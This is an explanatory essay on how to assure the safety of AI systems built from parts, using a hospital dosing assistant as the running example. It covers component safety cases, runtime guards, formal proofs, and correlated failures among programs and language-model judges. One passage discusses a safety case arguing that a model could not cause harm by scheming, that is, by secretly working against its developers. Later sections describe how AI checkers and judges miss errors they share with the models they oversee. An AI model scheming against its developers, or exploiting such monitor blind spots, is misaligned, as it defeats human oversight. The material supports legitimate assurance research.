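The reasoning becomes sound if it has a starting point outside the circle. If a nurse weighs the child on admission, the first dose is right because the scales were right, the second because the first was, and so on. Rushby warns that circular reasoning of this kind can be unsound, and recommends a rule by K. L. McMillan that makes it sound under certain conditions. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) notes that McMillan's rule deals with guarantees that something will eventually happen. These guarantees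 can also be circular. If two programs each guarantee a reply after the other has replied, both can keep their contracts and wait forever. Even with a sound rule, the hospital should still weigh its patients, because a model that gets up to five doses in 1,000 wrong will eventually put an error into the chain, and the error will stay there.

Engineers also need to know what a part does when its neighbours fail. Rushby therefore gives each component a normal guarantee, numbered level 0, and one or more weaker guarantees for abnormal conditions, numbered from level 1. If a component's own faults are no worse than level 2 and every neighbour delivers its level 2 guarantee or better, the component must also deliver its level 2 guarantee or better. This rule prevents a domino effect in which each failure causes a worse one. Even a fallback that seems safe, such as having the checker block every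 dose with a missing weight, could contribute to a domino effect. If the retriever breaks down for a whole morning, the pharmacist will have hundreds of doses to work out by hand and may no longer catch nine wrong ones in ten.

### Parts made for unknown systems

Suppliers of chips, sensors and valves often have to design a part before they know what it will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier doesn't fully know the vehicle's safety goals, architecture or operating conditions, so it writes justified assumptions instead. The supplier then derives the part's safety requirements from those assumptions, and designs and validates the part against them. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part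 of the chip maker's safety documentation, calls these "assumptions of use" and requires all of them to be verified. The supplier also provides a safety manual. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, defines this manual as the constraints and activities required of anyone who builds the part into something larger.

IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, similarly requires a supplier who claims that an item complies with it to provide a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that this is because the engineer who assembles the system typically has no close knowledge of the part's design and depends on the manufacturer for its failure data.

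Using parts that comply with IEC 61508 does not make the assembled system safe. The standard's safety integrity levels, which grade reliability, apply to a whole safety function, such as shutting off a pipeline. Omron's *Suppliers Are Quoting That Their Products Conform To IEC 61508* (2025) explains this to customers who hope that compliant parts will be enough. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2023) says that too many buyers accept a certificate and never ask for the safety report. It adds that a certified controller is no substitute for a reliable valve, and that hardly anyone asks about the people, whom it calls the least reliable part.

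### Component safety cases for AI models

A hospital that builds a dosing assistant around a purchased language model is in the same position as a car maker that buys a chip, except that the model comes without a safety manual of this kind. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) recommends that AI developers supply component safety cases, which customers could use in safety cases for their own systems. The recommendation came from a twelve-week exercise in which four people tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its own deployments. They tried to apply it to an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. In the original safety case, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means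 secretly working against its developers.

The attempt failed for three reasons. First, the published case relied on oversight inside Google, but Barrett and colleagues note that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". Second, reviewers had taken "severe harm" in the case to mean losses above $1 billion, while the imaginary company's limit was $10 million. Third, the case had unanswered defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument).

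Barrett and colleagues want a component safety case to contain three things:

- The conditions under which its claim holds, and what the customer has to do to meet them. A hospital might learn, for example, that the claim covers only doses that another program checks.
- The known ways in which the model fails or attackers can exploit it, with data on reliability. This would tell the hospital how often the model confuses milligrams with micrograms, so that it need not find out for itself.
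- Results of capability tests, in a form that helps customers judge how capable an adversary their own controls must withstand. The results would apply to one identified version of the model, so that customers know when an update has made them out of date.

The exercise was small and the company fictional, so it is better evidence that one published case was hard to reuse than that the proposed replacement would work. The industrial comparison is also imperfect, because a chip maker can guess the main uses of a braking controller and write assumptions to match, while a language model may have millions of uses. Barrett and colleagues think a component case would be very useful to customers if it showed that a model could not cause serious harm even without oversight. They expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. A case based on the model's alignment would also work,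 but they know of none. Conditions of use and failure data would still help customers, even without a general claim that the model is safe.

### Dividing the system, the argument and the work

People who call for "modular" safety may want developers to divide the system, divide the argument about its safety, or let someone else do the testing. A developer can do any one of these without the others.

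A developer can build a system from parts with boundaries and interfaces, and can also write its safety case in sections that reviewers can check or replace separately. The sections can match the parts closely. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) divides the argument for a three-component system into eight sections: one for the system's contract, one for each component's contract, and four to show that the contracts fit together. But a developer can also write separate sections on accidents and misuse for a single undivided model.

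Testing is independent when people other than the builders do it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that a separate team verify machine-learned components and set its own requirements for test data. If teams write requirements independently and closely agree, that is a sign the requirements are sound. An independent team is also less likely to share the builders' blind spots or their wish to see the product pass. But even an independent team can test an undivided system only as a whole, while the hospital's own engineers can test the checker separately.

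### The missing specification

The main objection to treating a language model as a component is that it fails the condition on specifications. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems with machine-learned parts, argues that learned models have no meaningful functional specification, and that we may not even be able to say what correctness means for them. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is in effect its training examples, which can never cover every input. The problem is worse for a general-purpose assistant. A request for advice on a difficult letter, for example, has no single correct answer, so testers cannot count the wrong ones.

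Nobody can specify correct output for everything a language model might do, but a specification can cover a single use of the model. For example, a hospital can require proposed doses to agree with the retrieved documents. A specification can also rule out certain outputs without defining the best one. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) accepts that a complete specification is infeasible for all but trivial applications. It instead uses a contract that requires the output to meet stated conditions for every input that meets the assumptions. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) applies a similar idea to automatic emergency braking, where braking that starts in a known safe state must end in one. Engineers can state this without deciding exactly where the car should stop. Bloomfield and Rushby also define assurance negatively, as good reason to believe that certain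 harmful behaviours will not occur or will be very rare.

The reply works best for properties that a program can check, such as "no dose above the limit". "Never deceives the user" is also negative, but in borderline cases it is as hard to define as a correct answer. A negative property can also be too easy to satisfy. A model that refuses every request never proposes an overdose, but some patients would go untreated. The property also has to concern the right thing. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which deals with commitments by AI agents, points out that a payment recorded within budget does not rule out additional fees charged by the service.

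A list of forbidden outputs may also be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to show that anything in a system that does not derive from its requirements has no unacceptable effect. In a conventional program, this might be a few unused functions. A general-purpose language model in a dosing assistant can also write software, imitate a doctor and argue with the pharmacist, none of which the hospital required. The hospital can specify the doses it wants to prevent, but it cannot list everything else the model might do. It therefore has good reason to put the important guarantees in the checker's contract and rely on the model for as few as possible.

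## Ways of dividing an AI system into parts

Researchers disagree about how to divide an AI system into parts. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the model as a single part, separate from the rest of the system. Conjecture hoped to divide the reasoning into steps that could each be tested separately. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal separates the AI from a mathematical description of the world it acts in. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, look for parts that training has already produced.

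### Guards around an untrusted model

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI". A developer who aims at safe AI tries to make the model itself trustworthy through training, fine-tuning and built-in restrictions, and then counts its good behaviour as evidence in the safety case. A developer who aims at safe use gives that behaviour little or no weight and relies on simpler components around the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective. They point out that engineers already had similar methods for critical systems containing bought-in programs of uncertain origin.

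The main method is runtime verification, in which a guard checks whether a property holds in the circumstances that actually arise and acts when it doesn't. Showing before use that the property holds in every circumstance, as engineers normally would, requires understanding how the component works. The hospital therefore has to show that the checker recognises every overdose and that blocking one is safe, rather than that the language model never proposes one. Blocking a dose usually delays treatment by a few minutes, but a guard on an aircraft can't just switch the controls off, so it needs another way to fly the aircraft.

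Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. An AI flies the aircraft, and two conventional systems act as a guard: a navigation system tracks its position, and a guidance system takes over if it is about to leave. Engineers can test the guard without the AI by feeding it positions on both sides of the boundary. They can also change the job so that a guard becomes possible. For example, an automatic shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with cyclists, but not if it runs on its own fenced track.

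Guards are much harder to build when the danger is difficult to detect. A guard for a self-driving car needs the car's braking distance, which engineers can calculate, and the locations of pedestrians, which usually take machine learning to work out. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". For example, if the perception system misses a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same model of the road will allow the car to hit them.

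Their example of the problem is the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the laser scanner classified her as "other", then as a vehicle, then alternated between the two, before switching to bicycle, unknown, and bicycle again. Because the label kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. A guard with a perfect model of braking would not have helped if it had relied on that software.

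Engineers can give the guard its own, cruder sensors, such as a simple radar that triggers the brakes. Such a guard can be assured, but it covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents with human drivers, and tests in which automatic braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A crude guard also interferes with good driving. If the radar would register a safe manoeuvre as dangerous, the main system has to use a worse one to avoid triggering the brakes.

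They propose putting another layer in between, as nuclear plants do. A plant's control system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if it exceeds them. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. In a car, the AI driver might recognise an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A second AI, built differently and designed only for safety, would detect an unidentified obstacle and change lanes. Without the second AI, the emergency guard would detect the same obstacle later and brake hard.

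Suppose the AI driver alone would trigger the emergency brakes once in 1,000 hours, and the second AI prevents nine in ten of these activations. The brakes then act once in 10,000 hours, which passengers may tolerate. The safety claim still depends on the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby do not multiply the two AIs' failure rates to claim a lower combined rate, because they see no feasible way to show that the failures are independent.

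They also suggest narrowing the conditions that each guard must handle. Engineers call the range of conditions in which a system may operate its operational design domain. A car could carry one guard for heavy traffic, with radar and emergency braking, and another for motorways, with longer-range cameras and a controller that lowers the speed. A detector would choose between them, so it would need assurance too. The hospital could use one table of dose limits for the children's ward and another for intensive care. Choosing the right table would be easier, because admission records already show which ward a patient is in.

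The most serious objection is that many guards for language models would themselves need AI. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is likely whenever AI provides the main function of a system, though they mention some exceptions. Conventional software can check certain answers that only an AI could find, and developers can probe for bias by running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs. A dose is easy to check against a known limit, but if the model writes that it has halved the dose "because of the kidney result", a table of limits cannot show whether that is good medicine. A persuasive reason may lead the pharmacist to approve a wrong dose that is under the limit.

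For such outputs, Bloomfield and Rushby want AI checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating this reliability requires the same statistics as black-box testing. To show with 95% confidence that an AI checker misses fewer than one bad explanation in 1,000, the hospital would need to test it on about 3,000 bad explanations like those the model really produces, and the checker would have to catch them all. This may be practical for a modest target, but not for one in a million.

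A narrow product is easier to guard than a general one, even if both contain the same model. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical advice system doesn't need to pass questions about chemical weapons to its model, so its builders can remove a whole class of hazards by restricting what reaches the model. A general assistant has to accept questions on almost any subject. Guards therefore best support the premise that parts can be tested separately when the harm is easy to recognise and the system can stop safely. In these cases engineers test the guard, but the model remains untested in the engineering sense.

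### Small modules that people can read

Other researchers wanted to divide the part of the system that guards leave whole. Eric Drexler's open agency model, from early 2023, replaces a single powerful agent with a structure more like an organisation. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose a plan, and separate components carry out limited tasks. Testers could give the critics plans with known flaws and count how many of the flaws they find. But a readable plan may not show why a model proposed it, and each AI role would still use a large network that nobody understands.

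Conjecture went further with Cognitive Emulation, which aimed to build AI that would, for example, play chess well for the same reasons people do. A module could be a neural network or ordinary code, but it had to produce what a human mind would logically produce at that step, with no unexplained side effects. Developers would mark any exceptions, much as programmers in the language Rust mark sections of code that lack its usual memory protections. The company also proposed testing the finished product by whether an organisation could replace its human workers with these systems without drastic changes in how it behaves.

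The expected benefit was that people could bound the system's abilities. Laws, contracts and workplaces are designed for beings of roughly human ability, and people have long experience with them, so they would suit a system confined to that range. However, nobody fully knows why people are as safe as they are. If it is partly because they tire, fear punishment or work at a certain speed, a copy of their reasoning steps could leave those traits out.

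Leahy and Alfour gave a more concrete picture in their roadmap of December 2024. They modelled their approach on Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 learned to play the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs. GPT-4 acted in the game only through these programs. It wrote one for each skill, such as making a chest, and later programs could call earlier ones. The system therefore stored what it learned in code that people could read, measure and correct. Developers could review a program before it ran, pause it while it ran, or study a record of what it had done.

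If the hospital split the language model's job into steps in this way, the program that calculates the dose would do only arithmetic, so testers could check it as thoroughly as the dose-limit checker. The program that finds the right line of the guideline is harder to test. Conjecture demonstrated its platform with a single line of code that asked a language model for a random fluffy mammal. A line that asked for "the guideline that applies to this patient" would be just as simple to write, but all of the difficult work would still happen inside the model. Testers could measure errors by comparing the chosen guideline with the right one in 3,000 cases, and they would know which step had failed, but they would still lack the understanding that makes very low failure rates credible.

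Modules can also come to overlap. Leahy and Alfour found sensible programs in Voyager's library, including one for mining coal, but also narrower ones for catching exactly five fish safely and for mining five pieces of coal. The last was already in its second version. Programs that overlap like this are hard to specify, and a correction to one may leave the same fault in another. Preventing such sprawl was the central problem of the roadmap's third phase.

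The fourth phase dealt with what remained inside the network. Developers would teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check how the model generalised from it, and undo any lesson that had unwanted effects. Ideally they would start with an "empty" language model that had learned patterns but no facts. Leahy and Alfour hoped this would eventually allow unit tests for knowledge, like the small tests programmers write for single functions. They reported significant progress in teaching existing models this way, but called the research highly speculative and said a true empty model was too expensive for them to build.

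Cost and performance are the main practical objections. Conjecture admitted from the start that its path to advanced AI would be slower, and used chess as a comparison. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, required a great deal of specialised human design. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is simpler in some ways and far stronger. Similarly, language models with general training have overtaken systems that people assembled by hand. A weaker system can still be the right choice for a hospital if it is good enough and much easier to check. But a company that builds one has to find customers who will pay more for a system that is easier to check, or regulators who will require it.

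Modularity also does not by itself guarantee any safety property. Modules that are each readable can still interact in unexpected ways, and a system that reasons like a person may also deceive as people do. Anyone who claims that a particular modular design is easier to understand or fix has to show that it is.

Conjecture did not complete the programme before it wound down in 2026. ControlAI's profile *Connor Leahy* describes him as the campaign group's US executive director, now working on policy. Companies close for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence against the design. But general models of the kind Conjecture wanted to avoid have since become good at writing conventional programs that people and other software can check. These programs may provide some of what Conjecture wanted from readable code, even if the system that writes them remains a black box.

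### A world model, a specification and a verifier

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI in a 2024 position paper. Their approach would leave the AI opaque and require a proof about what it does. The proposal has three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI's actions meet the specification, or that the probability that they violate it is below a stated limit.

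A simplified example shows how this would work for the hospital. Suppose a drug spreads through a volume of 0.5 litres for every kilogram of body weight, and more than 15 mg per litre in the body is dangerous. The world model is then

concentration = dose / (0.5 × weight),

and the specification is that the concentration must not exceed 15. For a child of 20 kg, a dose of 100 mg gives 100 / 10 = 10 mg per litre, so the verifier accepts it. Since patients vary, a better world model might allow any volume between 0.4 and 0.6 litres per kilogram. The worst case is then 100 / 8 = 12.5 mg per litre, which still passes.

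These parts can be tested separately. Engineers can run the verifier on correct and incorrect proofs, doctors can read the specification, and researchers can compare the world model's predictions with measurements from blood samples. Nobody needs to understand how the AI chooses a dose, because a dose without a valid proof never reaches the patient.

The objection is that something proved about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. If the child is badly dehydrated and the drug spreads through only 0.3 litres per kilogram, the real concentration is 100 / 6, or about 16.7 mg per litre, even though every step of the proof is correct. The hospital could make the guarantee more believable by extending the range down to 0.3, but the highest dose it could then approve for any 20 kg child would be 90 mg, and a child who needs 100 mg would be undertreated.

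Space engineers have met the same limit. For the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified part of the landing system with a tool that checks every possible state of a design. This ruled out certain design errors for all permitted inputs, but it did not rule out a broken transistor or test whether the parachute would open.

The problem gets harder as the specification becomes more ambitious. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hoped that machines for making DNA would one day refuse to run without a proof of safety. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in a human body. In 2022, a leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium engineered to have very few genes. Faster computers and better AI will improve on this, but a model that predicts illness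 also needs measurements of real people, which theorem proving can't supply. Attackers make the problem worse by looking for cases that the model gets wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals speculative. Their criticism is strongest against the word "guaranteed". The approach resembles established engineering if one reads the result as a contract, in which the proof supplies the guarantee and the accuracy of the world model is the assumption. Reviewers also know where to look for errors, because any that remain must be in the world model, the specification, the verifier or the equipment. Bridge builders similarly work with calculated loads and add a margin because the calculations are estimates.

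Developers can make the world model more reliable by choosing a property that depends on less of the world. The drone's guard needs only the aircraft's position and a prediction of how it will respond to the controls. With such a narrow property, the proposal becomes much like an assured guard, except that it uses a proof where the guard would run a check. The more ambitious versions, which would rule out harm to people from any cause, need a world model that nobody yet knows how to build or test.

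### Parts found inside a trained network

A trained network is already divided into layers, and units within them, with exact boundaries. A tester can feed any numbers into one layer and record the output. But nobody wrote a specification for that layer, so the tester cannot say which outputs are wrong.

Interpretability researchers look for more meaningful parts. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something people recognise, such as the fact that a patient is a child. A circuit is a group of connected features that perform some task, such as lowering a dose for a child. Researchers can describe what these parts seem to represent, and the description serves as something like a specification. But it is a hypothesis, formed after training by looking at examples. A feature that responds to every mention of a child in 1,000 test documents may also respond to the word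 "minor" in "minor surgery".

The larger problem is that features don't have clean interfaces. Networks can represent more features than they have numbers to store them in, so the features overlap. Suppose a network uses two numbers to represent three features: "child", "kidney disease" and "injection". It can give them directions in the plane that are 120 degrees apart. A circuit that adjusts doses for kidney disease measures how far the two numbers point in the "kidney disease" direction. For an adult with kidney disease who takes tablets, the reading is 1. For a child with kidney disease who takes tablets, it is 1 + cos 120°, which is 0.5. If the child is also having an injection, the three directions cancel out and the reading is 0.

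Testers who tried one feature at a time would conclude that the kidney circuit works, but it would fail for the patient who most needs a lower dose. The arrangement works well on average in real networks because they use thousands of numbers, which makes any two features interfere much less, and because usually only a few features are active at once. But the result of a separate test may not hold for rare combinations of features, which matter most in a safety case.

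Each layer of a language model also adds its results to a shared list of numbers that all later layers can read. Partitioning on an aircraft's computer prevents this kind of sharing by stopping programs from writing to each other's memory. In a language model, a later circuit may depend on an unnoticed by-product of an earlier one. If researchers switch off a circuit to see what it does, other parts of the network may take over some of its work, making the circuit look less important than it is. Further training can also change any of the parts that researchers have identified, since nothing requires it to preserve them.

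Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had made progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but judged this "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". Features can still help auditors, who can investigate any that look suspicious. A developer who needs testable parts would do better to train separate networks for separate jobs and let them exchange only text or numbers that people can inspect. The parts would then have known interfaces, although each network would remain opaque inside.

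### Cheaper proofs for conventional software

Much of what surrounds a model is conventional software, including guards, verifiers and the programs that keep components apart. Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that such software has a stated property for every possible input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Until recently, few projects could afford formal verification.

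The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and a 200,000-line proof. That is 435 lines of code per person per year, so a hospital program of that length might have taken one expert a year to verify.

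Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this because proofs suit them unusually well. If a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that others have verified, so people need not trust the model. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, a company that specialises in such methods, describes an early stage of the change. Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to act as project manager.

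Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude had, by October 2026, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs use. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means feeding software unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Together, the proofs are 900 times as long as the one for seL4.

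OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains how the researchers avoided one of the hardest steps, writing specifications from nothing, by automatically converting existing fuzzing tests into formal statements. A fuzzing test runs a library on many inputs and looks for a crash. The corresponding statement is that no input of up to 64 MB causes a crash. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs could make a widely used library for reading data files write beyond its allotted memory.

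These results bear on the premise about rare harms, because a valid proof does not require millions of failure-free runs, and the missed bugs show how much even heavy testing can miss. The guarantees are narrow, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points into the libraries, on a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so a hospital whose machines have another type of processor would run different code and need another proof.

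The property is also modest, requiring only that the programs finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their own internal checks. A dose-limit checker that approved every dose could satisfy it. The seL4 proof established something stronger, that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable. OpenNET does, however, report one result closer to seL4's, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of a common compression method follows the method's published standard.

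For the dosing assistant, proofs could cover these parts:

| Part | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dose-limit checker | It blocks every dose above the limit in its table, for every input | Whether the limits are medically right and the weight is the patient's own |
| Record lookup in the retriever | It returns the record filed under the number it receives | Whether the record is current and the number is correct |
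| Kernel that separates the programs | The language model's program cannot change the checker's memory | Hardware faults, and misleading text sent through a permitted channel |
| Program that runs the language model | It performs the model's calculations as specified, without memory errors | Whether the proposed dose is right |

The entry for the checker goes further than the 200,000 tests around its limits, because a proof would also cover weights such as 20.4 kg and doses far from the limit. Somebody still has to write the statement to be proved and notice if it is the wrong one. If a typist has entered a limit of 80 mg per kilogram where the guideline has 8, the proof will still succeed.

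Nothing comparable exists for the language model. The network's size is only part of the obstacle. Researchers have proved for some small image classifiers that slight changes to a picture will not change the label, but Bloomfield and Rushby noted in 2025 that these methods had not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car. They added that this kind of stability is the wrong goal, since a detector can give the same wrong answer every time. People want the detector to detect what is there, and they want the hospital's model to give a dose that suits the patient. Neither property has a definition in terms of the network's numbers, so neither Claude nor anyone else has a statement to prove.

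## From tested parts to a safe whole

Suppose the hospital has good results for every part of its dosing assistant, including a proof for the dose-limit checker. It still has to work out from these results whether the whole system is safe. Several parts may fail on the same patient much more often than you would expect from their separate results, and an accident can happen even though every part has met its specification.

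### Multiplying failure rates

The simplest way to combine results is to multiply failure rates. Say the language model proposes an overdose in one request in 1,000. Testers write overdoses and give them to the checker with patient weights from the hospital's records. The checker passes one in 100 because some of the weights are wrong. The pharmacist misses one in ten of the wrong doses that arrive. An overdose reaches the patient only if all three fail, so multiplication gives 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million, which is the hospital's target.

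Multiplication is valid only for independent failures, where a failure of one part makes a failure of another no more likely. For two parts with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the general formula is

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance.

The covariance is zero if the failures are independent and positive if the parts tend to fail together. If the checker misses half of the overdoses that the model actually proposes, both parts fail once in 2,000 requests. The product of their separate failure rates is 0.00001 and the covariance is 0.00049, so multiplying the rates leaves out nearly all of the risk.

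| How the checker's misses relate to the model's errors | Overdoses that reach the pharmacist | Overdoses approved, if the pharmacist catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Checker misses half of the model's overdoses | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Checker misses all of the model's overdoses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The separate test results are the same in every row. The checker caught 99% of the overdoses that testers wrote, but the model's own overdoses may differ from those. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that two parts' failure rates alone guarantee only that both parts fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails.

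A small correlation is enough to cause this. In the middle row it is only 0.16, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the two parts always fail together. If two parts have the same failure rate p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is small, p² is negligible and the result is close to ρp. Making both parts ten times more reliable then reduces joint failures only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the failures were independent.

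Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several parts fail. In the dosing assistant, a wrong weight from the retriever can cause both the model and the checker to err. Parts can also fail together without a shared fault, because the same cases are hard for each of them. Suppose two AI checkers never err on 99% of requests. On the other 1%, perhaps those involving premature babies, each errs one time in ten, independently of the other. Each checker's overall failure rate is one in 1,000, so multiplying the two rates suggests that both will fail on one request in a million. The true rate is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000.

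The hospital could test for independence by giving the checker only overdoses that the model itself has proposed. If the checker caught 300 in a row, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100. But the model would need about 300,000 requests to produce 300 overdoses, as many as the hospital would need to test the model and checker together as a black box. So testing the parts separately saves no requests unless the hospital has another reason to assume independence. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for extremely reliable software, experiments cannot justify assuming independence and the other arguments for it are too weak.

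### Programs written separately

Another reason might be that different people built the parts. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

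Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, we would expect two or more to fail together in about 127 of the million tests, but this happened in 1,255. In two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one version. Shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle between them, but forgot one of the two possible cases, 0 and 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working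 alone make similar mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

The result also undermined a popular shortcut for testing. Some engineers had proposed running two versions of a program on many cases and counting an output as correct whenever the versions agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers. But if both versions made the same mistake, this test would count the wrong output as correct.

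The experiment used one small problem and student programmers. Knight and Leveson warned that the results might not apply to other programs, and said that voting could still help, though less than independence would predict. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. Further analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that small changes in how the teams worked would not have prevented many of the shared faults.

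Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 different models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Geometry was again the main difficulty. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

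Voting did help. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three with a majority vote failed 131 times. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that one program. No group of three failed more than 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting therefore protected well against a mistake that only one program made, but much less against one that several shared.

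Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern in a wider test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among three programs gave 43% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all three, the figure fell to 27%. Changing the prompt or the programming language made little difference, so varying the model is the better first step for a developer who wants varied programs. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on ordinary inputs.

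### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers now often use one language model to check the work of another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. One of their data sets had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

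These percentages measure how similar the mistakes are, not how often two models are wrong together. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree on more than a third of their mistakes too. But the similarity matters a lot if the hospital treats agreement between two models as a sign that a dose is correct.

Shared mistakes also matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so Goel and colleagues counted only agreement beyond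 what chance would produce. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them in this sense, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family gave 71% to a small Qwen model and 67% to a more accurate Llama model. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable.

A developer might hope to solve the problem with a larger panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

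9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be matters of judgement. Even so, when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

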